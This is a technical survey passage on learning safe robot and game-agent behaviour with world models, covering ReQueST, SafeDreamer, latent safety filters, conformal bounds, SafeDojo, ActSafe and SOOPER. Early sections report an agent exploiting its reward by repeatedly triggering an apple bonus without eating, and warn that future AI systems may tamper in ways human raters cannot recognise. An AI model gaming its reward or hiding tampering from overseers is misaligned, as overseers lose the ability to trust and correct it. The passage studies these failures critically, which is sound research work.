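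In the blocks task, R2D2 learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the run. This saturated the signal, so R2D2 could no longer detect the reward for an apple. ReQueST was the only method that learned the task, because its rewards came from people's ratings rather than from the blocks. ReQueST touched blocks more often than it fell in the other task, especially in small arenas, where blocks were in the way of the apples. The planner may have made this worse, since a sequence that turns once and then goes straight cannot steer around an obstacle.

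ReQueST's agent still sometimes exploited its reward. The sketches gave the highest score to standing next to an apple, so Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 for eating one. The agent received the bonus when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when an eaten apple vanished. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, then looked back and did it again.

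The bonus also weakens the priority the contractors gave to safety. With a discount of 0.99, a score of −1 at all 100 steps of a plan adds up to about −63. A single bonus in the first 46 steps outweighs this penalty. A plan could therefore spend nearly all its time at the cliff edge and still have a positive total. ReQueST has no cost limit that would rule out such a plan, and no theorem that bounds the number of unsafe events in deployment.

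When Rahtz and colleagues also tested the original labels of good, unsafe and neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. The sketches gave the reward model something to learn from in every clip with a visible apple. Performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches, so the 10 hours of rating were probably more than enough. The world model was the weaker component. Apples in its clips flickered in and out, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours, which made them harder to rate.

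### Training on safe runs alone

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the world model needed falls in its training data to help the agent avoid them, because if it did, the method would always require someone to fall. They removed every run that contained an unsafe event, trained a new world model on the rest, collected new sketches of its clips, and trained new reward models. In both tasks, the resulting agents were about as safe in deployment as before.

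The agent probably doesn't need to predict a fall. Safe runs can include many close views of the edge, and the contractors gave the lowest score to any clip in which the agent came too near. The reward model can then learn what "too near" looks like, and the planner can reject plans that lead there. A cliff edge is visible and the contractors already know it is dangerous, whereas nothing marked the destructive actions in the corridor example, so a log of safe runs could not show which actions were destructive.

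The experiment does not show that a world model can predict kinds of accidents that are absent from its training data. A model trained only on dry roads may predict that a car will stop in time on ice, and a person watching the clip will give it a good rating. People can rate only the outcome they are shown, so if the world model makes a dangerous action look harmless, the reward model learns that the action is safe.

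Several recent studies have found errors of this kind in robot world models. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested models on 484 action sequences known to fail. A model fine-tuned on the benchmark's official recordings predicted something like success for 80 per cent of them. On a physical robot arm, the figure was 90 per cent after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. The remedy was to alter the actions in successful demonstrations, run the altered versions to see which failed, and train on the results. This cut the figures to 38 per cent on average for the benchmark and 33 per cent for the arm.

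In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the robot fails to lift a milk carton in the real recording, but the world model shows a successful lift with no visual flaw. A person who saw only the generated clip would have no reason to doubt it. *WMPO* (2025) similarly describes imagined failures as unfaithful unless the model also trains on real runs of the policy it is meant to imitate.

However, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that a world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stopped short of its target. But the model's earlier training may have included failures, and a few realistic examples do not show how often it misses real failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that even models whose predicted success rates tracked the real ones could misrepresent which failures occurred and when.

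### Human mistakes, porcelain cups and hidden dangers

ReQueST relies on people who can explore without causing accidents. This was realistic for a video game that twenty contractors could learn quickly. Rahtz and colleagues contrast the game with helicopter flight, where only a few experts could record the runs. Aerobatics would be harder still, because the experts would have to fly the manoeuvres themselves to show how the helicopter behaves. One way to avoid extra risk is to record people doing work they would do anyway. These recordings may contain accidents, but the training would not cause any additional ones.

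The method also works best when some states are nearly unsafe, such as those near the edge of a cliff, where the agent can receive a bad rating and still turn back. Rahtz and colleagues describe a situation without such states, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and then it can't be saved.

They suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the world model will generalise to porcelain ones. The model might not need to predict that porcelain breaks, because a person who sees the cup falling can infer that it would. Alternatively, the robot might never learn about dropping but stay close to well-rated behaviour, in which the gripper remains closed. This would not have worked in the blocks task, where the direct route to an apple could lead through a block.

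Finally, people have to recognise the danger. The contractors in the blocks task knew that touching a red block was forbidden, so they could easily spot tampering. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may find ways to tamper that people cannot recognise. People could rate a clip of such tampering highly, and more such ratings would reinforce the mistake. Reddy and colleagues see a similar problem in tasks with very long-term consequences, such as planning a course of drug treatment, where a person may be unable to judge whether the agent is doing well.

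### Later work, in games and on robots

The closest successor to ReQueST is DROPJ. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested it with real users on a car-racing game. ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing to synthesise each 50-step clip for this game. With DROPJ, the user instead drives inside the world model for about five minutes and deliberately visits some unsafe states. DROPJ then cuts these drives into clips and shows them in pairs.

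For each pair, the user says whether each clip is safe, and states a preference only if both are. If only one clip is safe, its training label is 1, and if both are safe, the preferred clip's label is 0.75. Mistakes about safety therefore count for more in training than mistakes about speed. After 500 pairs and about 66 minutes of rating, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, but it tended to earn less reward.

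Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained in this way put safe behaviour first. The proof shows that safety labels have a stronger influence on training, but it gives no bound on how often the car will leave the road. The method also depends heavily on correct answers about safety. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the answers for pairs with at least one unsafe clip, performance broke down once the share of wrong answers passed 15 per cent. The recordings used to train the world model included some unsafe driving. The researchers left tests on physical hardware to future work.

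*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) instead uses interventions in which a human expert takes over from the agent. The algorithm predicts the states the agent would have reached and treats the intervention as a judgement on them, so each correction applies to several future steps. The experiments took place only in simulation.

Work on robots has mostly used imagined rollouts to improve task success. In *WMPO*, a learned reward model, instead of a person, labels each imagined trajectory 0 or 1, and these labels guide the policy's training. *VLAW* (2026) uses real runs to correct the world model, then trains the policy on rollouts from the corrected model. On a real robot, the success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, with a gain of 11.6 points from the generated rollouts. Neither project uses ReQueST's central step, in which people rate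 dangers in imagined clips before the robot acts.

People and AI models now check whether generated robot videos are realistic. For *WorldPhy* (2026), four annotators with experience in robotics judged about 2,000 videos on six aspects of physics and on whether the robot followed its instructions. *WorldPhy* uses their ratings to train a reward model that can score more videos. *RoboGaze* (2026) gives the task to vision-language models, which process both images and text. Standard models recognised only 17 per cent of flawless clips as flawless. Adding a second model to check the faults they reported raised this to 85 per cent.

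Such checks could remove badly distorted clips before anyone rates them for safety. They may not catch a clip like the one of the milk carton, which looks physically plausible but shows the wrong result for the robot's actions. Someone has to compare the clip with a real attempt to lift the carton to find that error.

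## SafeDreamer and safety filters for robots that see through cameras

ReQueST's planner combines danger and reward into a single score, so a large reward can outweigh a serious risk. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) treats danger separately, as a cost that the agent must keep within a limit. The agent belongs to the same Dreamer family as the Minecraft player, but its world model also predicts this cost.

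### Predicting cost from a camera image

As in the Doom agent, one network compresses each camera image into a short code, and another predicts the next code from the next action and a running summary of the past. The code and the summary together make up the model's internal, or latent, state. Three decoders translate a latent state into an image, a reward and a cost.

All these networks learn from the agent's own runs in the environment, which supplies the true reward and cost at each step. The agent can then imagine a rollout by predicting one latent state after another and adding up the predicted rewards and costs, without generating any images. Two more networks, called critics, estimate the reward and cost that would come after the rollout ends.

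The simplest version of SafeDreamer makes a new plan before every action:

1. The computer draws many action sequences, some from a bell curve over possible actions and some from a policy trained only for reward. It rolls each one out in the world model.
2. It scales the predicted cost of each sequence up to the length of a whole run and compares the result with the cost limit.
3. If enough sequences meet the limit, it discards the rest and ranks the remaining ones by reward. If too few do, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first.
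4. It moves the bell curve towards the best sequences and repeats the search. After a set number of rounds, it draws a sequence from the final curve, and the agent carries out the first action.

Scaling the cost limit to the plan's length makes the check strict. If a plan covers 15 steps of a 1,000-step run and the limit for the whole run is 2, the plan's predicted cost must stay below 0.03. One predicted step in a hazard with a cost of 1 therefore rules the plan out.

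A second version adds a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on cost. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

and adjusts λ as it learns, without letting it fall below zero. When runs in the environment cost more than the limit d, λ rises, and when they cost less, it falls. Suppose one plan has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. At a price of 0.5, the first plan is better, by 8 to 6.5 (leaving out λ × d, which is the same for both). At a price of 2, the second is better, by 5 to 2.

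Planning before every action is slow, so a third version trains a policy in advance on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, again with a penalty on cost. The robot then only has to run this policy.

The penalty weight depends on costs the agent has already incurred in the environment. If it starts too low, it rises enough only after the agent has exceeded the limit in some runs. The method therefore can't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit during training.

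### Low cost at the end, high cost on the way

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots reach goals, push objects and press buttons among hazards. They report almost no safety violations on various tasks, including some where the agent receives only camera images.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, ran SafeDreamer on the same benchmark for 5 million steps per task and separately recorded the cost during training. Their agents received sensor readings instead of images. The table compares SafeDreamer with TD-MPC2, a world-model planner that ignores cost.

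| Task | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: final cost per run | SafeDreamer: training cost per 1,000 steps | TD-MPC2: reward | TD-MPC2: training cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal, level 1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 27.5 | 51.5 |
| Point robot, goal, level 2 | 5.2 | 0 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 164.1 |
| Point robot, pushing | 12.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 35.3 |
| Point robot, buttons | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 33.4 | 121.9 |
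| Car, goal, level 1 | 6.6 | 0 | 12.7 | 34.8 | 56.3 |

In the car task, the trained SafeDreamer agent had a final cost of zero, but it accumulated about 63,500 units of cost over the 5 million training steps. A designer who looked only at the final cost would wrongly conclude that training was harmless. TD-MPC2, which ignores cost, accumulated about 281,500 units, so SafeDreamer is much safer to train than an agent of that kind.

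A final cost near zero can also mean that the agent has learned very little. In the button task, SafeDreamer earned a reward of 0.1, compared with 33.4 for TD-MPC2. Latyshev and colleagues report that SafeDreamer failed to learn on two tasks with four-legged robots. On one, it could not start collecting data because it needs runs longer than 16 steps and the robot's runs often ended sooner.

These figures come from researchers with a competing algorithm, SPOWL, who acknowledge that SafeDreamer is the state of the art on image-based tasks. In a later paper, *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) again describe SafeDreamer as the best method for short tasks on this benchmark, but argue that methods of its kind get worse as tasks grow longer.

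SPOWL follows a plan only if its critics rate the planned action at least as good as its policy's own choice on both reward and cost. In the car task, it earned a reward of 31.3 with a final cost of 1.0. But its training cost was 11.3 per 1,000 steps, only slightly lower than SafeDreamer's, and Latyshev and colleagues name early violations as its most notable limitation. They argue that an accurate world model needs data from hazards, but an agent can avoid every hazard only if it knows about them in advance. Early in training, the agent has seen few hazards, so its short-horizon cost predictions tend to be too low.

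### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty that rises each time the agent exceeds its safety limit reaches the right level by trial and error. In some tasks, a designer can calculate a sufficient penalty beforehand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) starts from the example of a car driving too fast towards a pedestrian. The car has not hit anyone yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The paper calls such a state irrecoverable.

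They assume that the environment has no randomness, that the designer can say which states are failures, and that an irrecoverable state always leads to failure within H steps. For the car, H is the time it needs to brake to a standstill. They then change the decision problem so that an agent that fails stays in the failure state for ever and receives a reward of −C at every step. If rewards otherwise lie between r_min and r_max, the optimal policy never takes an unsafe action as long as

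C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The proof compares two totals. After an unsafe action, the agent can collect at most r_max for H steps and then receives −C for ever, which adds up to

(r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H)/(1-γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever, so it can earn at least r_min/(1-γ). The formula for C makes the first total smaller than the second.

For example, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10. Then γ^H is about 0.904, and C has to exceed 1/0.904 − 1, or about 0.106. C can be this small because the agent receives the penalty at every step after failure. Discounted to the moment of failure, these penalties total about 10.6, which is just enough to cancel the reward the agent could have collected in the ten steps before. If failure can take 100 steps, C has to exceed 1.73, and for 500 steps, about 151.

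This result is stronger than a limit on expected cost because it rules out every failure. However, it applies only to a policy that is optimal in the real environment, and finding one requires perfect knowledge of what each action does. Thomas and colleagues prove a second theorem for a model that predicts a set of possible next states, assuming the true one is always in the set. The agent judges each action by the worst state in its set. If at least one action has a worst-case value of r_min/(1-γ) or more, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. Far from the recorded data, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this value, in which case the theorem does not guarantee safety.

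Their practical algorithm, SMBPO, departs from this theorem. It trains several networks and uses the average of their predictions instead of the worst, because using the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. It also collects its first data with a random policy. Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots and counted falling over or hitting the head on the ground as failure. SMBPO earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several safe methods without a world model, with far fewer failures. It still failed during training, which the theorem rules out when its assumptions hold.

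### Latent safety filters

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to failure. It can protect any policy, including a person with a remote control. Older filters need an exact description of the robot's state and a formula for failure, such as a minimum distance to a wall.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to specify. In their main example, a robot arm picks up an open bag of Skittles. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag upwards, it can no longer prevent a spill, even though the sweets are still in the bag. This is an irrecoverable state in Thomas and colleagues' sense, but the robot has to recognise it from camera images.

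The filter works with the latent state z of a world model. A classifier, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, gives each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. The value of a state is then

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the next latent state and E is the average over the model's predictions. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will pass through if it does its best to avoid failure. Suppose the bag's current score is 0.8, and even the best actions lead to a score of 0.3 and then −0.2. V is then −0.2, and spilling is unavoidable although the current image looks fine. The states with a negative V form the unsafe set.

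While V is positive, the filter lets the robot carry out the action its ordinary policy proposes. Otherwise, a safety policy takes over and chooses the action that leads to the highest V. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable threshold, so a designer can make the filter intervene earlier. The rule does not depend on reward, so a higher reward cannot make the filter allow a dangerous action.

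Nakamura and colleagues also tried the method on a task with a known answer. A simulated car drives at 1 metre per second, can turn by at most 1.25 radians per second, and must not hit a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading straight for the obstacle's centre cannot avoid a collision once it is within about 0.52 metres of the edge. The filter has to learn this boundary from 2,000 recorded runs of random driving.

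For complicated latent states, nobody can compute V exactly. Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning inside the world model. They start imagined rollouts from recorded images and, in the car task, stop them after 25 steps so that the rollouts don't drift too far from the data. The robot needs no demonstrations of how to recover from danger, and learning V causes no further accidents. The recordings need to cover a wide range of situations, and Nakamura and colleagues include unsafe demonstrations.

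In tests, the learned monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, a measure that counts both missed dangers and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The filter reduced failures by 63.6 per cent compared with an unfiltered policy that imitated demonstrations. On the physical arm, people could grasp, move and pull the bag by remote control while the filter corrected movements that would have spilled the sweets, though this evidence is qualitative and doesn't include a failure rate. The filter also made a poor imitation policy safer without hindering a good one, and it worked with bag colours and backgrounds that were not in its training data.

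### Where the filter has no data

Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfectly computed V gives an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Gaps in this data are particularly dangerous because the equation for V counts a state as unsafe only if every action leads to failure. One false prediction that an action avoids failure is therefore enough to make an unsafe state look safe.

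Model exploitation can occur in the safety filter itself. Suppose a tipping bag of sweets will spill whatever the arm does, but the recordings only show this for nine of ten possible movements. If the model wrongly predicts that the tenth movement keeps the sweets in, the maximum in the equation comes from that movement, so V is positive and the filter lets the ordinary policy carry on. The safety policy would also choose the tenth movement if it took over.

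Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe the same problem in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Overly optimistic predictions outside the training data can make a filter miss failures that were absent from its training and even some that were present. They therefore treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. If the world model's uncertainty about the tenth movement is above a threshold, the movement no longer counts as an escape, so V becomes negative. The filter also intervenes earlier, before the robot reaches a state from which it can only move into unfamiliar states.

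Like other forms of pessimism, this rule also blocks harmless actions that nobody recorded, and it fails if the model is confidently wrong.

A latent state can also lack the relevant information altogether, as with the delivery robot whose model no longer represented an obstacle. No threshold on V can then separate safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways of bringing in the safety labels:

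- Train a classifier on top of a finished world model.
- Include the labels when training the world model, as SafeDreamer does with its costs.
- Train a separate image encoder on the labels alone and place it beside the world model.

The first design depends on a code that the world model learned for other purposes. The other two train the encoder directly to keep the details that separate safe states from unsafe ones, provided that the labelled data includes both.

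### Conformal prediction in a small example

Designers can use conformal prediction to decide how much error to expect from a model. It turns the model's errors on held-out data into a bound on the error of its next prediction, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

Suppose a model predicts where a robot's gripper will be one step later. We test it on nine recorded steps held out from training, and the errors, in order of size, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 8 centimetres. If the next step comes from the same source as these nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The chance that it is the largest is 1 in 10, so the next error will be at most 8 centimetres with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

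With n test errors and an allowed failure rate of δ, we round (n + 1) × (1 − δ) up to a whole number k and use the k-th smallest error as the bound on a new error. If k is larger than n, there are too few tests for a finite bound. The method requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

The 90 per cent is an average over the choice of test steps and the next step, so it does not necessarily hold in each situation. If 5 per cent of steps take place next to an obstacle, the model could exceed its bound at all of them and still meet a 95 per cent guarantee overall.

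### Pixels to Proofs

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to plan safely from camera images. In its method, SLS², a world model predicts latent states, and an additional network estimates the directions in which the model tends to be wrong for each state and action. These estimates give an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the prediction, and conformal prediction sets its size from held-out recordings.

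The planner then computes a tube around each planned path. The tube contains every latent state the robot could reach if the error at each step stayed within its ellipsoid, given that the controller steers back towards the plan. SLS² accepts a plan only if the whole tube lies both in the region that a classifier marks as safe and in the region that the calibration data covers well.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent states and the robot's commands stay inside the tube for all T steps of the plan. Nath and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability, δ, equally among the steps. For a 15-step plan with δ = 0.1, each step may fail with probability at most about 0.0067, and the designer needs at least 149 test transitions to get a finite bound.

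The tube describes latent states, so a second calibration has to connect it to real obstacles. Nath and colleagues use images that violate the constraint to set the classifier's threshold, so that a new violating image is classified as safe with probability at most δ. The tube theorem does not account for this error, which has many chances to occur during a long run. The theorem also relies on a linear approximation of the model near the planned path.

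Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. The calibration data comes from the policies that made the recordings, such as a trained expert or a scripted planner, while the guarantee covers steps that the new planner chooses. In one task, an arm has to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. The recorded movements tend to lift the cube higher, so the robot has to depart from typical recorded behaviour to meet the constraint.

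Searching for the best plan also favours plans that the model overrates, as it did in Doom. If the planner compares 100 plans, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of an error beyond the bound, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one plan has such an error. The planner's failure rate could be far above 5 per cent, even though the bound is correct for a plan chosen at random.

Nath and colleagues try to limit the problem by calibrating on runs with random starting points and goals, and by keeping the tube close to the calibration data. Neither measure proves exchangeability. A designer could recalibrate with runs of the new planner, but would first have to run it on the real system, and any later change to the planner would put exchangeability in doubt again.

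They tested the method in simulation on three tasks, with 35 starting points and goals for each. The first was the cube task. In the second, a two-joint arm had to keep one joint within a narrow range, and in the third, a pair of arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table shows the percentage of runs that satisfied the constraint.

| Method | Joint range | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
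| Planner without constraint | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Latent safety filter | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Planner with constraint but no tube | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| SLS² | 100 | 94 | 100 |

The tube makes a large difference in the last two tasks, where small prediction errors were enough to make the other planners violate the safety constraints. In the rope task, the latent safety filter did worse than no filter at all, because its learned value function V did not separate safe states from unsafe ones. Nath and colleagues trained this filter as a comparison, and Nakamura and colleagues might have got better results from it. But the failure shows that a filter can add risk if nobody has checked its value function on the task.

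Even with 35 safe runs out of 35, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The method is also slow. It took 0.65 seconds to plan each step of the rope task, which was recorded at 20 steps per second. On physical arms, Nath and colleagues tested the planner only without safety constraints, so the safety guarantee is still untested with a real camera and a real obstacle.

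### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies SafeDreamer's penalty for unsafe behaviour to vision-language-action models, the large robot models that SafeLoop protects. The policy trains in a world model that generates video, running 16 imagined rollouts from a starting image and an instruction such as moving an object to a plate. One network uses the generated frames to score how well each rollout completes the task. Another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step from the current latent state and the next eight proposed actions.

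Training makes rollouts more likely if they have above-average reward and below-average cost. A multiplier η sets the weight of cost, and after each group of rollouts the algorithm changes it to

η + 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2)

or to zero if the result is negative. An average cost of 0.3 therefore raises η by only 0.005. Since training lasts for just 20 to 100 updates, the starting value matters a great deal. On one task, the share of runs that succeeded without a collision was 38 per cent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2 and 26 per cent with 0.6. The researchers chose 0.2, so part of the method's performance comes from tuning on the benchmark.

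The world model and the two networks learned from 1,500 simulated runs for each of four groups of tasks, and half of these runs contained collisions. Across the four groups, an engineered simulator supplied 3,000 runs with collisions, which would have been expensive to collect on a physical robot. To adapt the system to the real arm, the researchers added only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

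The table compares SafeDojo with several methods that started from the same robot model. The figures are percentages of runs. "Near" means obstacles stood close to the target object, as in training. "On the path" means they stood further away, in positions that none of the methods had trained on.

| Method | Near: success | Near: success without collision | On the path: success | On the path: success without collision |
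|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.1 | 39.0 | 52.1 | 43.4 |
| WMPO (world model, no cost) | 60.6 | 44.9 | 55.8 | 46.1 |
| SafeVLA (cost limit, no world model) | 54.3 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 49.6 |

SafeDojo has a clear lead when obstacles are in familiar positions, but the lead almost disappears when they are in new ones. Even in the familiar setting, about 11 per cent of all runs completed the task but hit something. On a physical Franka arm, SafeDojo completed 76 per cent of runs across five tasks, and 70 per cent without a collision. These were the best averages of any method tested, but the researchers advise caution because they ran few trials.

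SafeDojo limits the average predicted probability of contact over the 16 riskiest steps of each rollout, rather than the expected accumulated cost of a CMDP. A rollout with three steps of certain contact and no other risk scores 3/16, about 0.19, which is within the limit of 0.2. The average score at the end of training was 0.101, but the researchers state that this does not establish that the robot meets a cost limit in deployment. The training labels record only whether contact occurred, so brushing against a cushion and knocking over a glass get the same label.

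## How SOOPER learns on the real system within a cost limit

SafeDreamer learns about hazards partly by running into them, so it cannot guarantee staying within the cost limit during training. Any algorithm that learns on the real system without exceeding the limit needs some information about the environment before it starts.

Suppose two possible worlds fit everything a learner has seen so far and differ only in the effects of two untried levers. In world A, the red lever destroys the machine and the green one is harmless, while in world B the effects are swapped. Because the learner has the same data in both worlds, it behaves the same way. If it pulls the red lever next with probability p and the green one with probability q, it destroys the machine with probability p in world A and q in world B. It is certain to avoid this in both worlds only if p and q are both zero, so it can never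 try either lever, and the corridor was a row of twenty such choices.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, accordingly call safe exploration without any assumptions "an ill-posed problem". Several kinds of prior knowledge offer a way out:

- A known-safe policy. The learner survives in both worlds if it keeps following this policy. As and colleagues assume that at least one such policy exists at the start, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.
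- Smooth dynamics. If similar actions have similar effects, the learner can move away from familiar behaviour in small steps. Suppose a car at throttle 0.50 passes an obstacle with 6 centimetres to spare, and a change of 0.01 in the throttle shifts its path by at most 1 centimetre. Every setting from 0.45 to 0.55 is then safe, although nobody has tried most of them. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, rely on an assumption of this kind.
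- A mentor. Someone who knows the machine can warn the learner about the dangerous lever. The expert in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, who takes over when the agent goes wrong, has a similar role. This only works for dangers that the mentor recognises in time.

Most proofs of safe learning on a real system combine a known-safe policy with a smoothness assumption. The policy is needed for a safe place to start, and the smoothness assumption is needed to justify trying new actions.

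### From resets at every step to resets between runs

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues gave an early safety proof for continuous states and actions in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They define safety using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at each step until the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

Wendl and colleagues point out two practical obstacles. Someone has to reset the system by hand at each time step, and the computer has to divide the state space into a grid. With ten grid points per variable, a walking robot with 17 state variables would need 10¹⁷ cells. The required access is what As and colleagues describe as a generative simulator, in which the learner can sample any state. A physical machine rarely allows this. A person can put a cart back at a chosen spot but cannot place a robot in mid-stride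 at a chosen speed.

SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which Wendl and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the successor to ActSafe, the algorithm in the 2025 paper. Both need a restart only between runs, and both depend on a learned model that includes a margin of error for its predictions. They come from the research group behind SPiDR.

### Plausible models and calibration

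For every state s and action a, the model gives a prediction μ(s,a) of the next state and a measure σ(s,a) of its epistemic uncertainty. A possible description f of the environment counts as plausible if

|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ β × σ(s,a)

for every state and action, and for each component of the state. The factor β sets the width of the margin. Suppose the model predicts that a car will move 20 centimetres, with σ = 0.5 and β = 2. Plausible distances then run from 19 to 21 centimetres. If the next version of the model gives 19.6 to 21.2, only distances from 19.6 to 21 remain plausible, because the learner keeps what is consistent with every version so far.

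The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1-δ, the true environment is always among the plausible ones. This is much stricter than the everyday meaning, by which a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. Here, the condition fails if the truth lies outside the margin for even one state and action. The conformal bounds in *Pixels to Proofs* were also weaker than this condition, since they covered an average over steps.

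In theory, a Gaussian process can meet the calibration condition. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits a function to data and gives an error band that widens away from the data. The designer chooses a kernel, which is a formula for how closely the outcomes of two actions should be related, and a number B, which limits how complicated the true dynamics can be as measured by the kernel. If both choices are right, a known result gives a β for which the model is calibrated.

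### ActSafe expands a set of safe policies

ActSafe evaluates each policy by its pessimistic cost, the highest expected cost under any plausible model. It begins with the known-safe policies and adds others that behave similarly. If a safe policy has a pessimistic cost of 6 and the limit is 10, a new policy qualifies if its cost can differ from the safe policy's by at most 4. When more data lower the safe policy's pessimistic cost to 4, policies whose cost can differ by up to 6 also qualify.

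ActSafe first expands the set by exploring without regard to the task. In each run, it chooses the safe policy whose trajectory the model can predict least well. After a fixed number of runs, it switches to maximizing reward.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1-δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the limit. It also guarantees that the final policy is within ε of the best one ActSafe could reach by such expansion. The number of runs needed for this guarantee grows at least with T⁶/ε², where T is the length of a run, so doubling the length multiplies the number of runs by at least 64.

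Using a Gaussian process, ActSafe incurred no cost in ten training runs on two small simulated tasks, a swinging pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. A version without pessimism incurred costs but learned to earn somewhat more reward.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used their disagreement as σ. They say that a network with random starting weights cannot ensure safety in practice, so they let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without counting costs. After that, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit far less than the methods they compared it with, including a version of SafeDreamer. A physical robot would need a padded room or close supervision during this initial data collection.

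### When SOOPER hands over control

Wendl and colleagues object that ActSafe's exploration phase uses computing time and real runs on a policy unrelated to the task. The agent may also earn very little reward during that phase. SOOPER works on the task from the first run and switches to the known-safe policy whenever the cost might exceed the limit.

Before each action a, SOOPER computes

Φ = cost so far + γ^t × Q(s,a)

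Q(s,a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a now and following the known-safe policy afterwards. The cost so far is the actual cost of the current run, discounted to its start. SOOPER takes the new policy's action if Φ is below the limit d, and otherwise uses the known-safe policy.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6. The model predicts a further discounted cost of 2, and SOOPER adds 3 for uncertainty, so the pessimistic remainder is 5. The sum is 11, and the known-safe policy takes over. The same situation can turn out differently in a later run:

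| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted remainder | Added for uncertainty | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 | Known-safe policy |
| After more data | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 9.5 | New policy |
| After more data, with a costlier start | 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 10.5 | Known-safe policy |

The rule depends on the total cost and does not forbid any particular event. If each collision costs 1, a limit of 10 allows several collisions before the known-safe policy takes over. With a limit of zero, Φ can never be below the limit, so the new policy never acts and SOOPER learns only from the known-safe policy's runs. SOOPER therefore doesn't suit tasks where a single collision is unacceptable.

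To get Q exactly, the computer would have to search all plausible models for the worst one, which is impractical. SOOPER instead uses the central prediction μ and adds λ × ‖σ(s,a)‖ to the cost of every step, where ‖σ(s,a)‖ combines the uncertainties of all the state's components. This is the same device as in MOPO and SPiDR. Wendl and colleagues prove that the result is at least as high as the worst plausible cost if

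λ = C × γ/(1-γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ_noise

where n is the number of state variables, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the environment's random disturbances, and C is the larger of the highest cost per step and a constant from the kernel.

The formula for λ is extremely conservative. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is 5,940. With a model uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step, the penalties would add up to 594, although no run's total cost can exceed 100. To keep the penalties below a limit of 5, the uncertainty would have to fall to about 0.000008. A Gaussian process would need well over 100 million measurements to reach that level of uncertainty at a single point.

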